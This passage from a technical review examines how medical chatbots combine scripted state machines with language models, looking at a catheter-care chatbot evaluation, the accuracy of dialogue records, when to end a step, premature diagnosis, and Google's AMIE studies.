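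The opposite error, sending a patient to the fallback when a script was available, also seems to be common. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) studied a smartwatch assistant that supports the health of older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. The assistant used a conventional classifier with a confidence threshold, and 6–7% of requests fell below it. The researchers labelled 3,030 different messages that triggered the fallback. About 71% were accidental, such as sound from a television. Of the 892 that users intended, 731 (82%) were clear requests for something the assistant could do.

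Typed messages have no background noise or speech recognition errors, so the proportions would differ in a text chatbot. But the same low score can still result from a vague request, an unsupported one, or a clear one that was misclassified. Schneider and colleagues recommend asking a clarifying question in the first case, explaining what the system cannot do in the second, and trying again to find the right function in the third, whereas the catheter chatbot sends all three to retrieval.

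### The comparison of three versions

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 50 example consultations, containing about 300 pairs of messages. One version of the chatbot used this model alone, another added retrieval, and the full version added retrieval and the state machines. All three had the same standing instruction to act as an oncology nurse, ask follow-up questions and keep to medical principles.

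The test used 43 questions from the hospital's earlier scripted chatbot: 11 about daily activities, 10 about catheter care, 9 about heparin, 8 about the insertion site, 4 about symptoms and 1 about an emergency. Three nurses with at least ten years' experience with these catheters read the three responses to each question, without knowing which version had produced them, and chose the most appropriate. A version won a question if at least two nurses chose its response.

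The version with state machines won 34 of the 43 questions (79.1%), and three questions had no winner. The state-machine version came first in every category, though less clearly on heparin, where it won six of nine questions. The nurses were unanimous on 23 questions and chose the state-machine version in 20 of those. Its other 14 wins were two-to-one decisions.

These counts imply that any two nurses agreed about two-thirds of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Lee and colleagues report Gwet's AC1, which corrects for it. If pₐ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

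AC1 = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The result was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.75, which the researchers describe as moderate.

They then used Cochran's Q to test whether the three versions could have been equally likely to win. When each question has exactly one winner, the formula reduces to

Q = (3 × ΣC² − N²) / N

where C is the number of wins for each version and N is the number of questions with a winner. The published value of 48.2 matches 34 wins for the full version, 4 for fine-tuning alone and 2 for retrieval, out of 40. A result that lopsided would be extremely unlikely if the versions were equally good (P < .001). In pairwise tests, the full version beat each of the others, and there was no significant difference between those two.

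After the 43 choices, each nurse rated every version once, from 1 to 5, on each of eight qualities. The state-machine version did best on actionability (whether patients could carry out the advice) and adaptability, averaging 4.67 on both. On efficiency it averaged 3.33, while fine-tuning alone averaged 4.00. With only three raters, the individual scores can be inferred from these averages. All three nurses gave fine-tuning alone a 4 for efficiency, and two of them gave the state-machine version a 3. The difference is small, but the nurses' later comments support it.

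The retrieval version did worst, scoring 1.67 for accuracy, completeness and overall quality. Lee and colleagues had expected retrieval to help. They suspect that the hospital's documents were too brief and that splitting them into paragraphs worked badly. They also acknowledge that the search had no minimum similarity, so the program inserted the three closest paragraphs however poor the match was. The paper describes a safety message that recommends a clinical visit when the search finds nothing, but this search would always find something, so the message would hardly ever appear.

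### Other explanations for the nurses' preference

The statistical tests treat the questions as the sample, so the results show that these three nurses would very likely prefer the state-machine version on more questions of the same kind. They don't show whether nurses elsewhere would agree, and the study covered only one hospital, which has its own rules on things like dressing changes and who may flush a catheter.

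The blinding was also weak. The state-machine version produced longer responses with several turns of question and answer, so the nurses could tell it apart even without knowing how it worked. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may have "severely compromised" the blinding. A nurse who believes a good consultation starts with questions might prefer the version that asks them, whatever advice it gives.

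A more basic problem is that the state machines added content as well as order. Two nurses had written the state machines' questions and instructions for these consultations, while the retrieval version used short educational documents and the fine-tuned version used what it had learned from 50 example dialogues. The nurses may have preferred the full version mainly because its text was better. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have given the retrieval version the same 30 plans as documents. If the nurses had still preferred the full version by a wide margin, the fixed order would be the more likely reason.

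The questions also suited the scripts, because they came from a chatbot that the same hospital had built around common inquiries, and the 30 machines cover much the same subjects. Users of that earlier chatbot also typed single words and fragments, so a test of the new chatbot's routing would need messages like those, as well as some that fit no machine. Lee and colleagues do not report how many of the 43 questions reached a machine, so readers can learn little from their result about how well the routing works.

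Safety received the least testing. Only one question concerned an emergency, so the 100% score in that category reflects a single win. The nurses rated safety by reading the responses, and nobody counted how often each version left out a required question or gave dangerous advice. No patients took part. The base model was a small one from 2024. A much stronger model might ask more of the right questions without a script, which would reduce the advantage of the state machines.

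In the preprint of January 2026, the team claimed "superior clinical feasibility" and reported that most of the nurses thought the extra turns had reduced safety risks. In the published paper, which passed peer review in June, the team dropped both statements and called for tests with patients before anyone makes claims about safety.

### When an answer is unclear

The design has a weakness that the comparison did not examine. Suppose the fever machine asks whether the patient's temperature is above 38°C, and the patient replies "I don't have a thermometer." The reply is neither yes nor no, and if the model judge labels it unclear, the program ends the machine and passes the message to retrieval.

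At that point the script no longer protects the patient. The search looks for paragraphs similar to a sentence about thermometers, and the closest ones may be about supplies. The model might still ask about chills or recommend a call to the hospital, since it has a standing instruction to ask follow-up questions. But no rule requires it to do either or returns the patient to the fever machine. The component now handling a possible infection received 1.67 out of 5 for accuracy when used on its own.

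That rating is limited evidence because it comes from three nurses who judged answers to complete opening questions. Retrieval might do better mid-conversation, where it can draw on earlier exchanges, or it might do worse, because a short reply gives the search little to match. Lee and colleagues chose this arrangement to give patients a timely response, and it does prevent the repetition that makes scripted chatbots frustrating.

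The program could prevent this more safely by asking the question once more in different words, or by asking a related question, such as whether the patient has chills or feels hot to the touch. If the answer is still unclear, the machine could follow the branch for the more dangerous possibility. In the fever plan, a patient who cannot rule out a high temperature would then get the same referral as one who reports 38.5°C. This would send some people to hospital unnecessarily, so it makes sense only for questions where a wrong "no" could do serious harm.

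A clear answer can also contain more than the machine can use. A patient might reply, "No, but my arm has gone numb." If the program recognises the "no" and moves on, the numbness doesn't affect the path, because the machine has only two branches and no field for a new symptom.

### Extra turns and how to avoid them

The nurses' main complaints about the state-machine version were that its responses contained unnecessary information and its conversations took too many turns. One nurse said there were "so many back-and-forths just to get to that answer", which was only a phone number. Another said that when a patient answered "no" to a question about a symptom, the chatbot immediately said it could not give a detailed consultation and told the patient to contact the hospital. The patient might then wonder why they had not called in the first place. But the same nurse thought this version felt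 more like a real conversation than the scripted chatbot she had used before.

Lee and colleagues attribute the extra turns to a design that asks for one piece of information at a time. If a patient writes "I flushed the line at ten, and now I've got 38.5 and I'm shaking", the machine still goes through its questions in order. Lee and colleagues propose that a language model extract every relevant fact from each message, in effect giving the chatbot a record, and that the program skip any question the patient has already answered. From the message above, the model would extract the heparin flush, the temperature and the shivering, and the machine could go straight to the referral without breaking the order of the protocol.

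Skipping questions carries its own risk, because each question also lets the patient correct a misunderstanding. If a patient writes "it was 37.2 last night, but I feel worse now", a careless extraction would store 37.2 as the current temperature and skip the question that would have revealed the fever. The program could ask the patient to confirm any fact that would rule out a referral, and skip questions freely where a mistake would do little harm. This would bring back some of the extra turns, but only where they protect the patient. Lee and colleagues have not yet tested either part of their remedy.

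Conversations that end with only a phone number need to give the patient more information at that point, such as why they should call and what to watch for until then. Asking fewer questions would not fix this. The nurses asked for more expert cases with detailed questions for each situation. Because writing state machines by hand takes experts so much work, Lee and colleagues also suggest building future ones partly from ontologies, which are formal maps of how clinical concepts relate.

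## Recording answers and deciding when to move on

A program can safely skip a question only if it has correctly recorded the answer from an earlier message. Every transition condition that tests a field also depends on this record, so the quality of the record limits how safely a hybrid system can move from step to step.

### From free text to named fields

*FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes a telephone agent that enrols mothers in rural India in a programme of care before and after birth. Its form has 12 fields, including the caller's name, her district and whether she is pregnant. Some fields belong to only one branch. For example, the agent asks about the length of the pregnancy only if the caller says she is pregnant.

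After each answer, speech recognition produces a transcript, and a language model extracts a value for every field the caller has just answered. Each field has a type: free text, a number, a date, yes or no, or one option from a list. Ordinary code then checks the values, for example that a phone number has ten digits and that a child's date of birth is in the past. The code stores the values that pass, works out which branch applies and picks the next question, which a second language model puts into words.

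When a value fails its check, the agent asks again, up to a set number of times. After that, the code skips the field or, for some fields such as the district, ends the call. If the caller says she doesn't know the answer to an optional question, the agent moves on. In a conversation about symptoms, repeated failure is a reason to bring in a human, though ending the call may be tolerable for an enrolment form.

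Fields in a medical record need more values than "yes", "no" and blank. The "chest pain" field, for example, could have at least five, each of which calls for a different action.

| Value | What happened | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The patient reported it | Follow the urgent branch |
| Denied | The patient said there was none | Skip the question |
| Unknown | The patient was asked but isn't sure | Rephrase, or assume the worse case |
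| Not asked | Nobody has raised it | Ask |
| Conflicting | Two answers disagree | Ask which is right |

The most dangerous mistake is to confuse "denied" with "not asked". If a program records "no" for chest pain when nobody has asked about it, a doctor who reads the record will assume the patient has none, and the state machine will skip the question. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hippocratic AI, a company whose voice agents telephone patients, avoids this. Each field in its system holds either a value of the right type or the symbol ⊥, which means unfilled. This separates "no" from "no answer yet", but a designer would need another value to distinguish a question nobody asked from one the patient couldn't answer.

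### How a record goes wrong

Updating the record at each turn is called dialogue state tracking. *Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples* (2025) describes the record yₜ after turn t as the old record plus the changes Δyₜ from the latest exchange:

yₜ = Δyₜ ∪ yₜ₋₁

An error can therefore be new, or it can come from an earlier turn. The paper sorts new errors into several types, which in a clinical conversation might look like this:

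- **Missed value.** The patient mentions flushing the catheter at ten, but the record contains no flush.
- **Wrong field.** The patient is allergic to penicillin, and the program lists penicillin as a current medicine.
- **Missed deletion.** The patient explains that the rash belongs to her son, but it stays in her record.
- **Invented value.** "My usual painkiller" becomes "paracetamol".
- **Wrong overwrite.** The patient says her husband's temperature is 37, and the program replaces her own reading of 38.5.

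Some fixes for one type of error make another more likely. For example, the merging code in the motivational interviewing system prevents entries from being lost by accident, but it can also keep an entry the patient has withdrawn unless the model can mark it for deletion.

Replacing an old answer with the newest one works for a simple correction, such as "38.5, sorry, 37.5". It works badly when a patient denies having any allergies and later mentions getting hives from penicillin. Neither statement corrects the other, so the program should record both and ask the patient to clarify. Until the patient does, the program should act on the answer that would be more dangerous to ignore, which here is the possible allergy.

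Hippocratic AI builds its record in two passes. During the call, one component works out which question on the form the patient is answering, and another extracts the answer from a short stretch of recent conversation. The short window makes it less likely that an old remark ends up in the wrong field. For names, phone numbers, email addresses, medicines and dates, the agent repeats the value to the patient and stores it only after the patient confirms it. After the call, a second pass extracts each answer again from the whole transcript and flags conflicts. A final step chooses between the two versions or marks the field as unresolved.

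Human reviewers checked every field in a random 2.5% of the company's calls in late 2025. They corrected 0.117% of fields in one period and 0.17% in another, and made at least one correction in 0.58% and 0.44% of calls, respectively. Speech recognition or other parts of the software caused the errors in 60% of the affected calls, and the form-filling model caused the rest. Mukherjee and colleagues report form-filling error rates of 0.5% for the whole system, 15.0% for the company's main model alone and 64.6% for GPT-4o.

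These are the company's own figures, and they describe the record after the second pass, which is the right measure for paperwork. But a state machine has to choose the next step during the call, using the less thoroughly checked record from the first pass.

### How small errors add up

If a program gets each field right with probability a, and the errors are independent, it gets all n fields right with probability aⁿ. At 95% accuracy per field, a 12-field record is entirely correct about 54% of the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54).

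Reading answers back to the patient greatly reduces errors. If the patient catches a share c of the errors, the error rate per field falls from 1 − a to (1 − a)(1 − c). If patients catch four errors in five, for example, the error rate drops from 5% to 1%, and all 12 fields are right about 89% of the time (0.99¹² ≈ 0.89). The value of c is uncertain, though, because a tired patient may agree to a long summary without checking it. Confirming each answer separately probably catches more errors, but it adds turns to a conversation that patients may already find too long.

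Real errors are rarely independent. A bad phone line, for example, can spoil every answer in one call. If errors always occurred together, 95% of records would be perfect and 5% would be wrong throughout. Hippocratic AI's errors probably cluster too, because if they were independent, its figures for fields and calls would imply that forms had only about five fields in one period and three in the other.

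Dalmia and colleagues measured how errors build up over a call. Five women recorded scripted answers in Hindi under varying conditions, such as background noise, and the researchers combined the recordings into 960 simulated calls. The table shows how often each model extracted a turn correctly and what share of the form's fields was correct at the end. One pair of columns uses perfect transcripts, and the other uses transcripts from Scribe v2, the speech recogniser the team chose for its agent.

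| Model | Turns correct, perfect transcript (%) | Fields correct, perfect transcript (%) | Turns correct, real speech (%) | Fields correct, real speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.79 | 99.95 | 98.62 | 89.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.15 | 99.66 | 98.94 | 93.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.96 | 100.00 | 88.83 | 89.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.34 | 98.35 | 96.76 | 90.10 |

With perfect transcripts, code repaired many of the models' mistakes. All of Gemini 3 Flash's errors came from returning numbers as text. The code converted these before storing them, so the final form had no errors. With real speech, even GPT-5.5 finished with about one field in ten wrong. Dalmia and colleagues attribute the larger form-level loss to errors that accumulate across turns. For example, if the system records the wrong answer to "are you pregnant?", it also asks the wrong next question.

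Validation rules catch impossible values but not plausible wrong ones. A phone number with one wrong digit still has ten digits, and a misheard temperature can still look normal. The share of callers whose whole form is correct cannot be higher than the share of correct fields, and is probably much lower. However, the test replayed fixed answers, so its results don't account for errors the agent might correct by noticing a problem and asking again.

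### Records that last beyond one conversation

A record that carries over to the next session has to distinguish lasting facts from those that expire. An allergy should stay, perhaps with an occasional request to confirm it. A temperature should return to "not asked", since last Tuesday's reading could otherwise lead the program to skip today's question. Storing a date with every value lets ordinary code apply these rules, which is harder if only a prose summary is carried forward.

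It also helps to record what patients say separately from what a model infers about them. Otherwise, a guess such as "reluctant to take tablets" could enter a summary and reappear months later as an established fact. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who reports taking a new medication for two weeks and might be worried about side effects, pleased with the progress or thinking of stopping. The paper's system, PUMA, stores the stated fact in a memory and separately estimates the person's hidden state, revising the estimate after each message. The memory has a short-term part for the current session and a long-term part for goals, preferences and history.

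In simulated conversations, Hippocratic AI's main model scored 92% on using information from earlier calls, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. The company designed the system to remember patients and chose a 2024 model as its baseline, so the comparison is weak evidence of how current models would do with the same notes.

### Deciding that a step is finished

The main ways to test whether a step is complete are a fixed rule, a trained classifier, a model judge and a count of turns.

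The simplest fixed rule requires every mandatory field to have a usable value. *Proactive Knowledge Inquiry in Doctor-Patient Dialogue* (2026) defines completion as the first turn at which all mandatory fields and predefined risk checks are satisfied. The fields can come from existing clinical guidance. For example, *Using Medical Algorithms for Task-Oriented Dialogue in LLM-Based Medical Interviews* (2025) turns medical algorithms (step-by-step decision guides) into a graph of questions for patients in emergency departments.

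*AIPatient Arena* (2026) provides direct evidence that models need such a list. It tested language models in simulated consultations based on health records, and most of them often failed to ask about past medical history. GPT-5.5 left it out 92.8% of the time, GPT-5 87.1%, and even the best model shown, HuatuoGPT-o1, 61.8%.

Fixed rules are less useful when the decision to move on depends on the quality of the answer. "Pain: yes" fills a field, but the patient may have been about to describe something important. In therapy, no simple field can show that a person has reflected enough on a memory.

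A classifier learns when to stop from conversations that people or programs have labelled as ready or not ready to end. *CLARITY* uses one in triage. *CaRT* (2025) trained a small model to decide when a medical interview had gathered enough information. Using the model led to more correct diagnoses than stopping after a fixed number of questions, and it also did better than a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning. A classifier is fast and its errors are easy to measure, but it needs labelled examples and may be unreliable on patients unlike those in its training data.

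A language model can judge when to move on without being trained for the task. It only needs a question such as "has the patient said enough to move on?" This makes it attractive for open-ended steps, and the 12-step therapy chatbot uses this method. Counting turns does not take into account what the patient says, so it is useful mainly as a limit on the other methods. A minimum number of turns keeps the chatbot from moving on too soon, and a maximum prevents endless questions.

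| Method | If it fires too early | If it never fires |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A misread answer fills the last field, and the program skips a question it still needs to ask | A patient who can't answer gets the same question again and again |
| Trained classifier | The conversation looks like finished ones from training but lacks an unusual, important symptom | An unfamiliar kind of patient keeps getting questions |
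| Model judge | A plausible guess passes for sufficient evidence, and advice begins too soon | The patient may give up before receiving any advice |
| Turn count | A low limit cuts off someone with a slow or complicated story | With no limit, nothing rescues a conversation in which the other tests fail |

### How well models judge that they know enough

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tested this judgement with 1,050 published medical cases. A model received one new fact per turn and had to either wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. If C(t) is the set of diagnoses still compatible with the facts at turn t, and y* is the correct one, the evidence becomes sufficient at

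t* = min{t : C(t) = {y*}}

A diagnosis before t* is premature, even if it is correct. Waiting at or after t* is a delay. Three other language models marked t* in each case, and Feng and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered too early in 99.1% of cases. Larger and newer models answered early less often, but they frequently waited too long or never answered at all. The researchers tested seven models with reasoning mode on and off, and all seven answered too early more often with it on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest rate of early answers among the seven with reasoning off, at 24.6%. Turning reasoning on raised its rate to 97.3% and lowered the accuracy of its answers from 70.5% to 28.5%.

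In the conversations that reached t*, the models gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86, yet many still failed to commit to it, so a lack of medical knowledge does not fully explain their failures. Rearranging the facts before t* also changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, which is a concern because patients tell their stories in any order.

The definition of t* is stricter than many clinical decisions require. A nurse can send someone with a fever and a catheter to hospital without knowing the exact diagnosis. But the pattern persisted when Feng and colleagues allowed a margin of one or two turns. In cases where a model had answered early, making it wait until t* raised accuracy by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. Because t* isn't known in real use, they built a system that makes the model cite its evidence and checks the citations before accepting a diagnosis.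 This improved accuracy by 12.0 to 51.1 points across five models.

A simpler remedy is to tell the model to be careful. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tried this with psychiatric cases. Without such an instruction, most diagnoses were premature. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in only about a quarter of the opening situations that called for it, and Claude Opus 4.6 in more than half. The cautious prompt greatly reduced premature diagnoses, but in many cases the model never reached a diagnosis. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models on questions that included 191 written by physicians to elicit inappropriate answers. Without safety instructions, the models gave such answers to 78% of those 191 questions. The instructions reduced hasty answers in all five models but did not eliminate them.

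A wrong no from the judge can be corrected on the next turn, but a wrong yes moves the conversation on, usually for good. The risk of a wrong yes grows with each check, so a judge that seems accurate on single decisions can still be poor at controlling a whole step. If a judge has a 5% chance of a wrong yes at each check, and the program runs it after each of eight messages, the chance of leaving the step too early is about 34% (1 − 0.95⁸), assuming independent errors.

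Designers can limit this risk by combining methods. *MoBayes* (2026) calculates the probability bₜ(d) of each disease d outside the language model, which only handles the wording. Its stopping rules are fixed:

- Before a minimum number of turns, T_min, keep asking.
- After that, give the most probable diagnosis as soon as its probability reaches a threshold τ.
- If no diagnosis has reached τ by the maximum, T_max, decline to give one.

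The last rule is especially important for patients. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that reaches the ten-turn limit must give a diagnosis from the evidence it has. That is reasonable in a test, where every case needs a score, but a system in a clinic that runs out of turns should usually hand the conversation to a human.

### AMIE's record and its three phases

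Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. It combines a detailed record with a model judge. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built on Gemini 2.0 Flash that can also interpret skin photographs, heart tracings (ECGs) and medical documents. Its conversations have three phases: taking the history, presenting a diagnosis and plan, and answering the patient's remaining questions.

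During the first phase, AMIE maintains a patient profile with fields for the main complaint, symptoms that are present or absent, past illnesses, medicines, family history and other background. The profile also contains a ranked list of the information AMIE still needs. After the first few exchanges, AMIE starts a private list of possible diagnoses, which it updates as the patient answers.

In a separate call, Gemini then uses the conversation and the current diagnoses to decide whether AMIE has enough information to move on. Saab and colleagues call this the continuation decision. If not, AMIE asks about one of the gaps or requests a photograph or document. If so, AMIE starts the second phase by asking further questions that could confirm or rule out the leading diagnoses. Gemini also decides when AMIE may present its list of 5 to 10 conditions, and a management plan follows.

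In one example, a patient describes itchy red spots on her hands and waist, and says her husband has started itching too. AMIE's private list of possible diagnoses has scabies first, then lice and contact dermatitis. Its knowledge gaps include what the rash looks like, so it asks for a picture. The photograph shows the spots in a line, which raises AMIE's confidence in scabies, and it then asks whether the husband has a similar rash.

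In another published example, a woman with fatigue and weight gain attaches her blood test results to her first message. Several turns later, the record still lists thyroid test results as a gap, along with her constipation and her gain of 4 kg, both of which she has already reported. AMIE discusses the test results only when she asks what they mean, and a less confident patient might not have asked.

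AMIE's structure is much looser than the catheter chatbot's. The phases fix the broad order, but a language model chooses the questions and decides when each phase ends. No rule guarantees that AMIE will ask about any particular symptom. Saab and colleagues acknowledge that the order can also be too rigid when a patient mentions an allergy after hearing the plan, because AMIE has by then left the phases in which it would revise its conclusions.

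### The evidence from patient actors and simulated patients

Saab's team tested AMIE with actors who played patients in 105 scenarios. For each scenario, the actor had two text chats, one with AMIE and one with one of 19 primary care doctors from India and Canada, without being told which was which. Three specialists then rated each of the 210 consultations.

AMIE's lists of diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. The specialists rated it higher on 7 of 9 measures of how it handled images and documents, and it did better on 29 of 32 other measures of the consultation. Its advantage in accuracy was statistically significant for cases with clinical documents, but not for skin photographs or ECGs on their own. Doctors don't usually work by text chat, and differences in style may have revealed which consultations were AMIE's.

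This comparison does not show how much the phases contributed. To examine this, a separate experiment compared the full system with the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, given only a prompt. The prompt-only version had instructions for the medical field, but it had no phases and nothing to direct its questions towards uncertainties. Both versions talked with simulated patients, and another copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the conversations. Each cell of the table gives the prompt-only result first, then the result for the phased system.

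| Cases | Correct diagnosis ranked first (%) | Information gathering (1–5) | Conversations with invented information (%) | Management plan (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photos, PAD-UFES-20 | 75 → 84 | 4.00 → 4.05 | 0 → 0 | 4.14 → 4.18 |
| Skin photos, SCIN | 49 → 54 | 3.99 → 4.02 | 1 → 1 | 3.60 → 3.89 |
| Clinical documents | 89 → 98 | 4.00 → 4.17 | 0 → 4 | 4.48 → 4.57 |
| ECGs, PTB-XL | 20 → 28 | 4.00 → 4.03 | 0 → 1 | 3.60 → 3.64 |

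The phased system ranked the correct diagnosis first more often in all four sets, by 5 to 9 percentage points. Its scores for gathering information barely changed, which is surprising for a design meant to produce a better history. The extra accuracy may come less from the order of the steps than from repeatedly reassessing the diagnosis with additional model calls. The experiment added the profile, the private diagnoses, the targeted questions and the phases at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

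AMIE invented information slightly more often when it used the phases, and the rate reached 4% in the cases with documents. The scoring counts a misremembered fact as invented, so one possible cause is that AMIE repeated mistakes from its own record. Saab and colleagues call the rates negligible.

The same base model powered the doctor and the judge and helped create the patients' scenarios, so all three may share blind spots. In an earlier set of text-only consultations, the judge's rankings agreed with a specialist's about as well as another specialist's did, so its scores have some credibility. But the experiment did not count omitted questions or missed emergencies, the two failures a state machine is best suited to prevent. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so the result may not hold for them.

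### AMIE in a primary care clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE in a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before seeing a doctor or nurse practitioner. The clinician received the transcript, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in October 2026.

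This version had five phases, including a short intake at the start and a separate phase for checking the diagnosis. Before giving its assessment, AMIE summarised what it had understood and invited the patient to correct it. It could sometimes revise its assessment in the final phase, which partly addresses the problem of the allergy that comes up late. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations, then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were taking too long.

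A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop the conversation if the patient asked, or if there was immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, significant distress caused by the AI, or a potential for clinical harm. None of the 100 conversations met these criteria. Physicians spoke up three times, once to rule out an emergency by clarifying symptoms, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats.

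With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For either base model alone, with about 50 conversations, the limit is nearly 6%. The patients were also at relatively low risk, because clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Two people reached the chat anyway because their real concern differed from the reason on their booking, and the team removed them from the study. Nobody who took part was sent to emergency care, so the study did not test whether AMIE can recognise someone who needs it.

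The diagnostic results cover the 98 patients who also attended their appointments. Eight weeks later, three physicians used each patient's chart to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 cases (90%), ranking it in the top three in 73 (about 75%) and first in 55 (56%).

These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement, without confirmation from a diagnostic test. Many of the clinicians had seen AMIE's list before the appointment, so it could have influenced the diagnoses the researchers used to score AMIE. AMIE tended to be more accurate in these cases, but the difference was not significant, and the cases may have been easier.

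Reviewers who did not know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. The clinicians had the advantage of an examination, the patient's medical records and, in most cases, AMIE's transcript.

Reviewers found AMIE's questions about past illnesses inadequate in two of the 98 cases and its questions about medicines inadequate in one. These rates are far lower than the omission rates in *AIPatient Arena*, which may be partly because AMIE's profile of the patient has a field for past illnesses. But the two studies used different models, patients and scoring, so comparing them doesn't show whether the profile helped.

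Brodeur and colleagues also examined AMIE's private estimates and found that its confidence rose as conversations went on, but higher confidence did not go with greater accuracy. This is a concern for systems such as *MeDxAgent* (2026), whose basic version ends the consultation once the model reports at least 95% confidence, since a model's confidence may rise simply because the conversation has gone on longer.

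The study had no comparison group, but it can show that patients will use AMIE and that clinicians can supervise it. Of the 114 people who began, 100 finished, and clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful in 75% of their survey responses. The study cannot show that appointments went better than they would have after a paper questionnaire. It also cannot show that the phases made AMIE safer, because no patient used the same model without them. Google has continued testing AMIE in simulations, including a version barred from giving advice and one for live video consultations, which Palepu (2026) presented in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*. To measure what the phases add for real patients, researchers would have to randomly assign people to AMIE or to the same model with only a prompt, and count the questions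 each system missed.

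## Putting the script in the prompt or the training data

Google compared AMIE with the same model given only a prompt, but that prompt did not include phases for the model to follow. A prompt that contains the clinical protocol is a closer alternative to a state machine. The nurses' fever plan, for example, would fit in three sentences. With such a prompt, the model has to work out where the conversation stands and what should come next.

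When the script is in the prompt, clinicians can write and revise it in ordinary language. The model can answer an unexpected question and then return to the script, but nothing outside the model checks whether it returns. A designer can also put the script in the training data by fine-tuning the model on conversations that follow it.

### How much the model decides

Designers who rely on the model still choose how much of the conversation to write for it. The table applies four options to the fever plan, starting with the one that gives the model the least freedom.

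| What the prompt contains | In the fever plan | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Only the turns allowed next | "Ask for the temperature" | Which allowed turn fits, and how to word it |
| The full script | Every question and branch the nurses wrote | Also where the conversation is in the script |
| Key questions and a strategy label | The temperature question and the label "question" | Also when to ask it, and what to say in between |
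| A list of phases | "Find out what is wrong, then advise" | Also what to ask, and when each phase is over |

A program that supplies only the allowed turns has to track the current step, so that option is nearly a state machine. In the other three options, the model tracks the step itself.

### A full script in the prompt

*Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these options with the same expert material. Fifteen people with degrees in clinical or health psychology wrote dialogues to encourage physical activity. The dialogues cover 26 topics, such as setting a goal or coping with bad weather, and contain 1,876 utterances in trees that branch according to the client's answer. They draw on motivational interviewing, which helps people find their own reasons to change, and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on unhelpful thoughts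 and habits.

In the first study, 43 people each talked with four chatbots:

- The scripted chatbot used only the experts' sentences and paths.
- The unguided model was GPT-4o, in its August 2024 version. Its prompt told it to act as a psychotherapist and gave the topic with a short definition.
- The fine-tuned model had the same prompt, but the researchers had trained it on the experts' dialogues.
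- The prompted model had the full script for the topic in its prompt.

Sun and colleagues call the last two "script-aligned generation". Participants rated each chatbot from 1 to 5 after using it.

| Chatbot | Expert questions asked (%) | Topics finished (%) | Empathy | Motivation to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 98.8 | 100 | 2.53 | 2.86 |
| Unguided model | 12.6 | 85.7 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
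| Fine-tuned model | 70.2 | 71.4 | 2.94 | 3.00 |
| Prompted model | 96.4 | 97.6 | 3.07 | 3.42 |

The share of expert questions asked is a measure that favours scripts, because the unguided model had never seen the questions and scored only when it happened to ask one of them. It may have asked others that were just as good, but those did not count.

The gap between the prompted and fine-tuned models is more informative, because both had some access to the script. The prompted model could read the questions in its prompt, while the fine-tuned model had to reproduce them from training. The fine-tuned model also brought fewer topics to a natural end than the unguided one. But 1,876 utterances is very little training data, so a larger set might have worked better.

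Participants found all three language-model chatbots significantly more empathetic than the scripted one, and gave the three similar scores. The improvement in empathy therefore probably comes more from the model's freedom to respond to what people wrote than from the script. Only the prompted model scored significantly higher on motivation than the scripted chatbot, and it also beat the fine-tuned one. It was significantly better than the unguided model only at staying relevant and following the style of motivational interviewing. Participants rated their motivation by answering a single question right after the chat, so the score is weak evidence of whether anyone exercised more.

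It is also unclear how much control the prompted model was under. Sun and colleagues write that it received only the valid next turns from the tree, but the prompt they published contains every dialogue path for the topic. It tells the model to find the relevant path and to stay close to the script if nothing matches. It also asks the model itself to do a breadth-first search, which examines all the options at one level of a tree before going deeper. If the published prompt is the one they used, the 96.4% measures how well GPT-4o could follow a full script with no outside control. The conversations must have been short, however, because participants finished all four and the questionnaires in about half an hour.

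### Writing only part of the script

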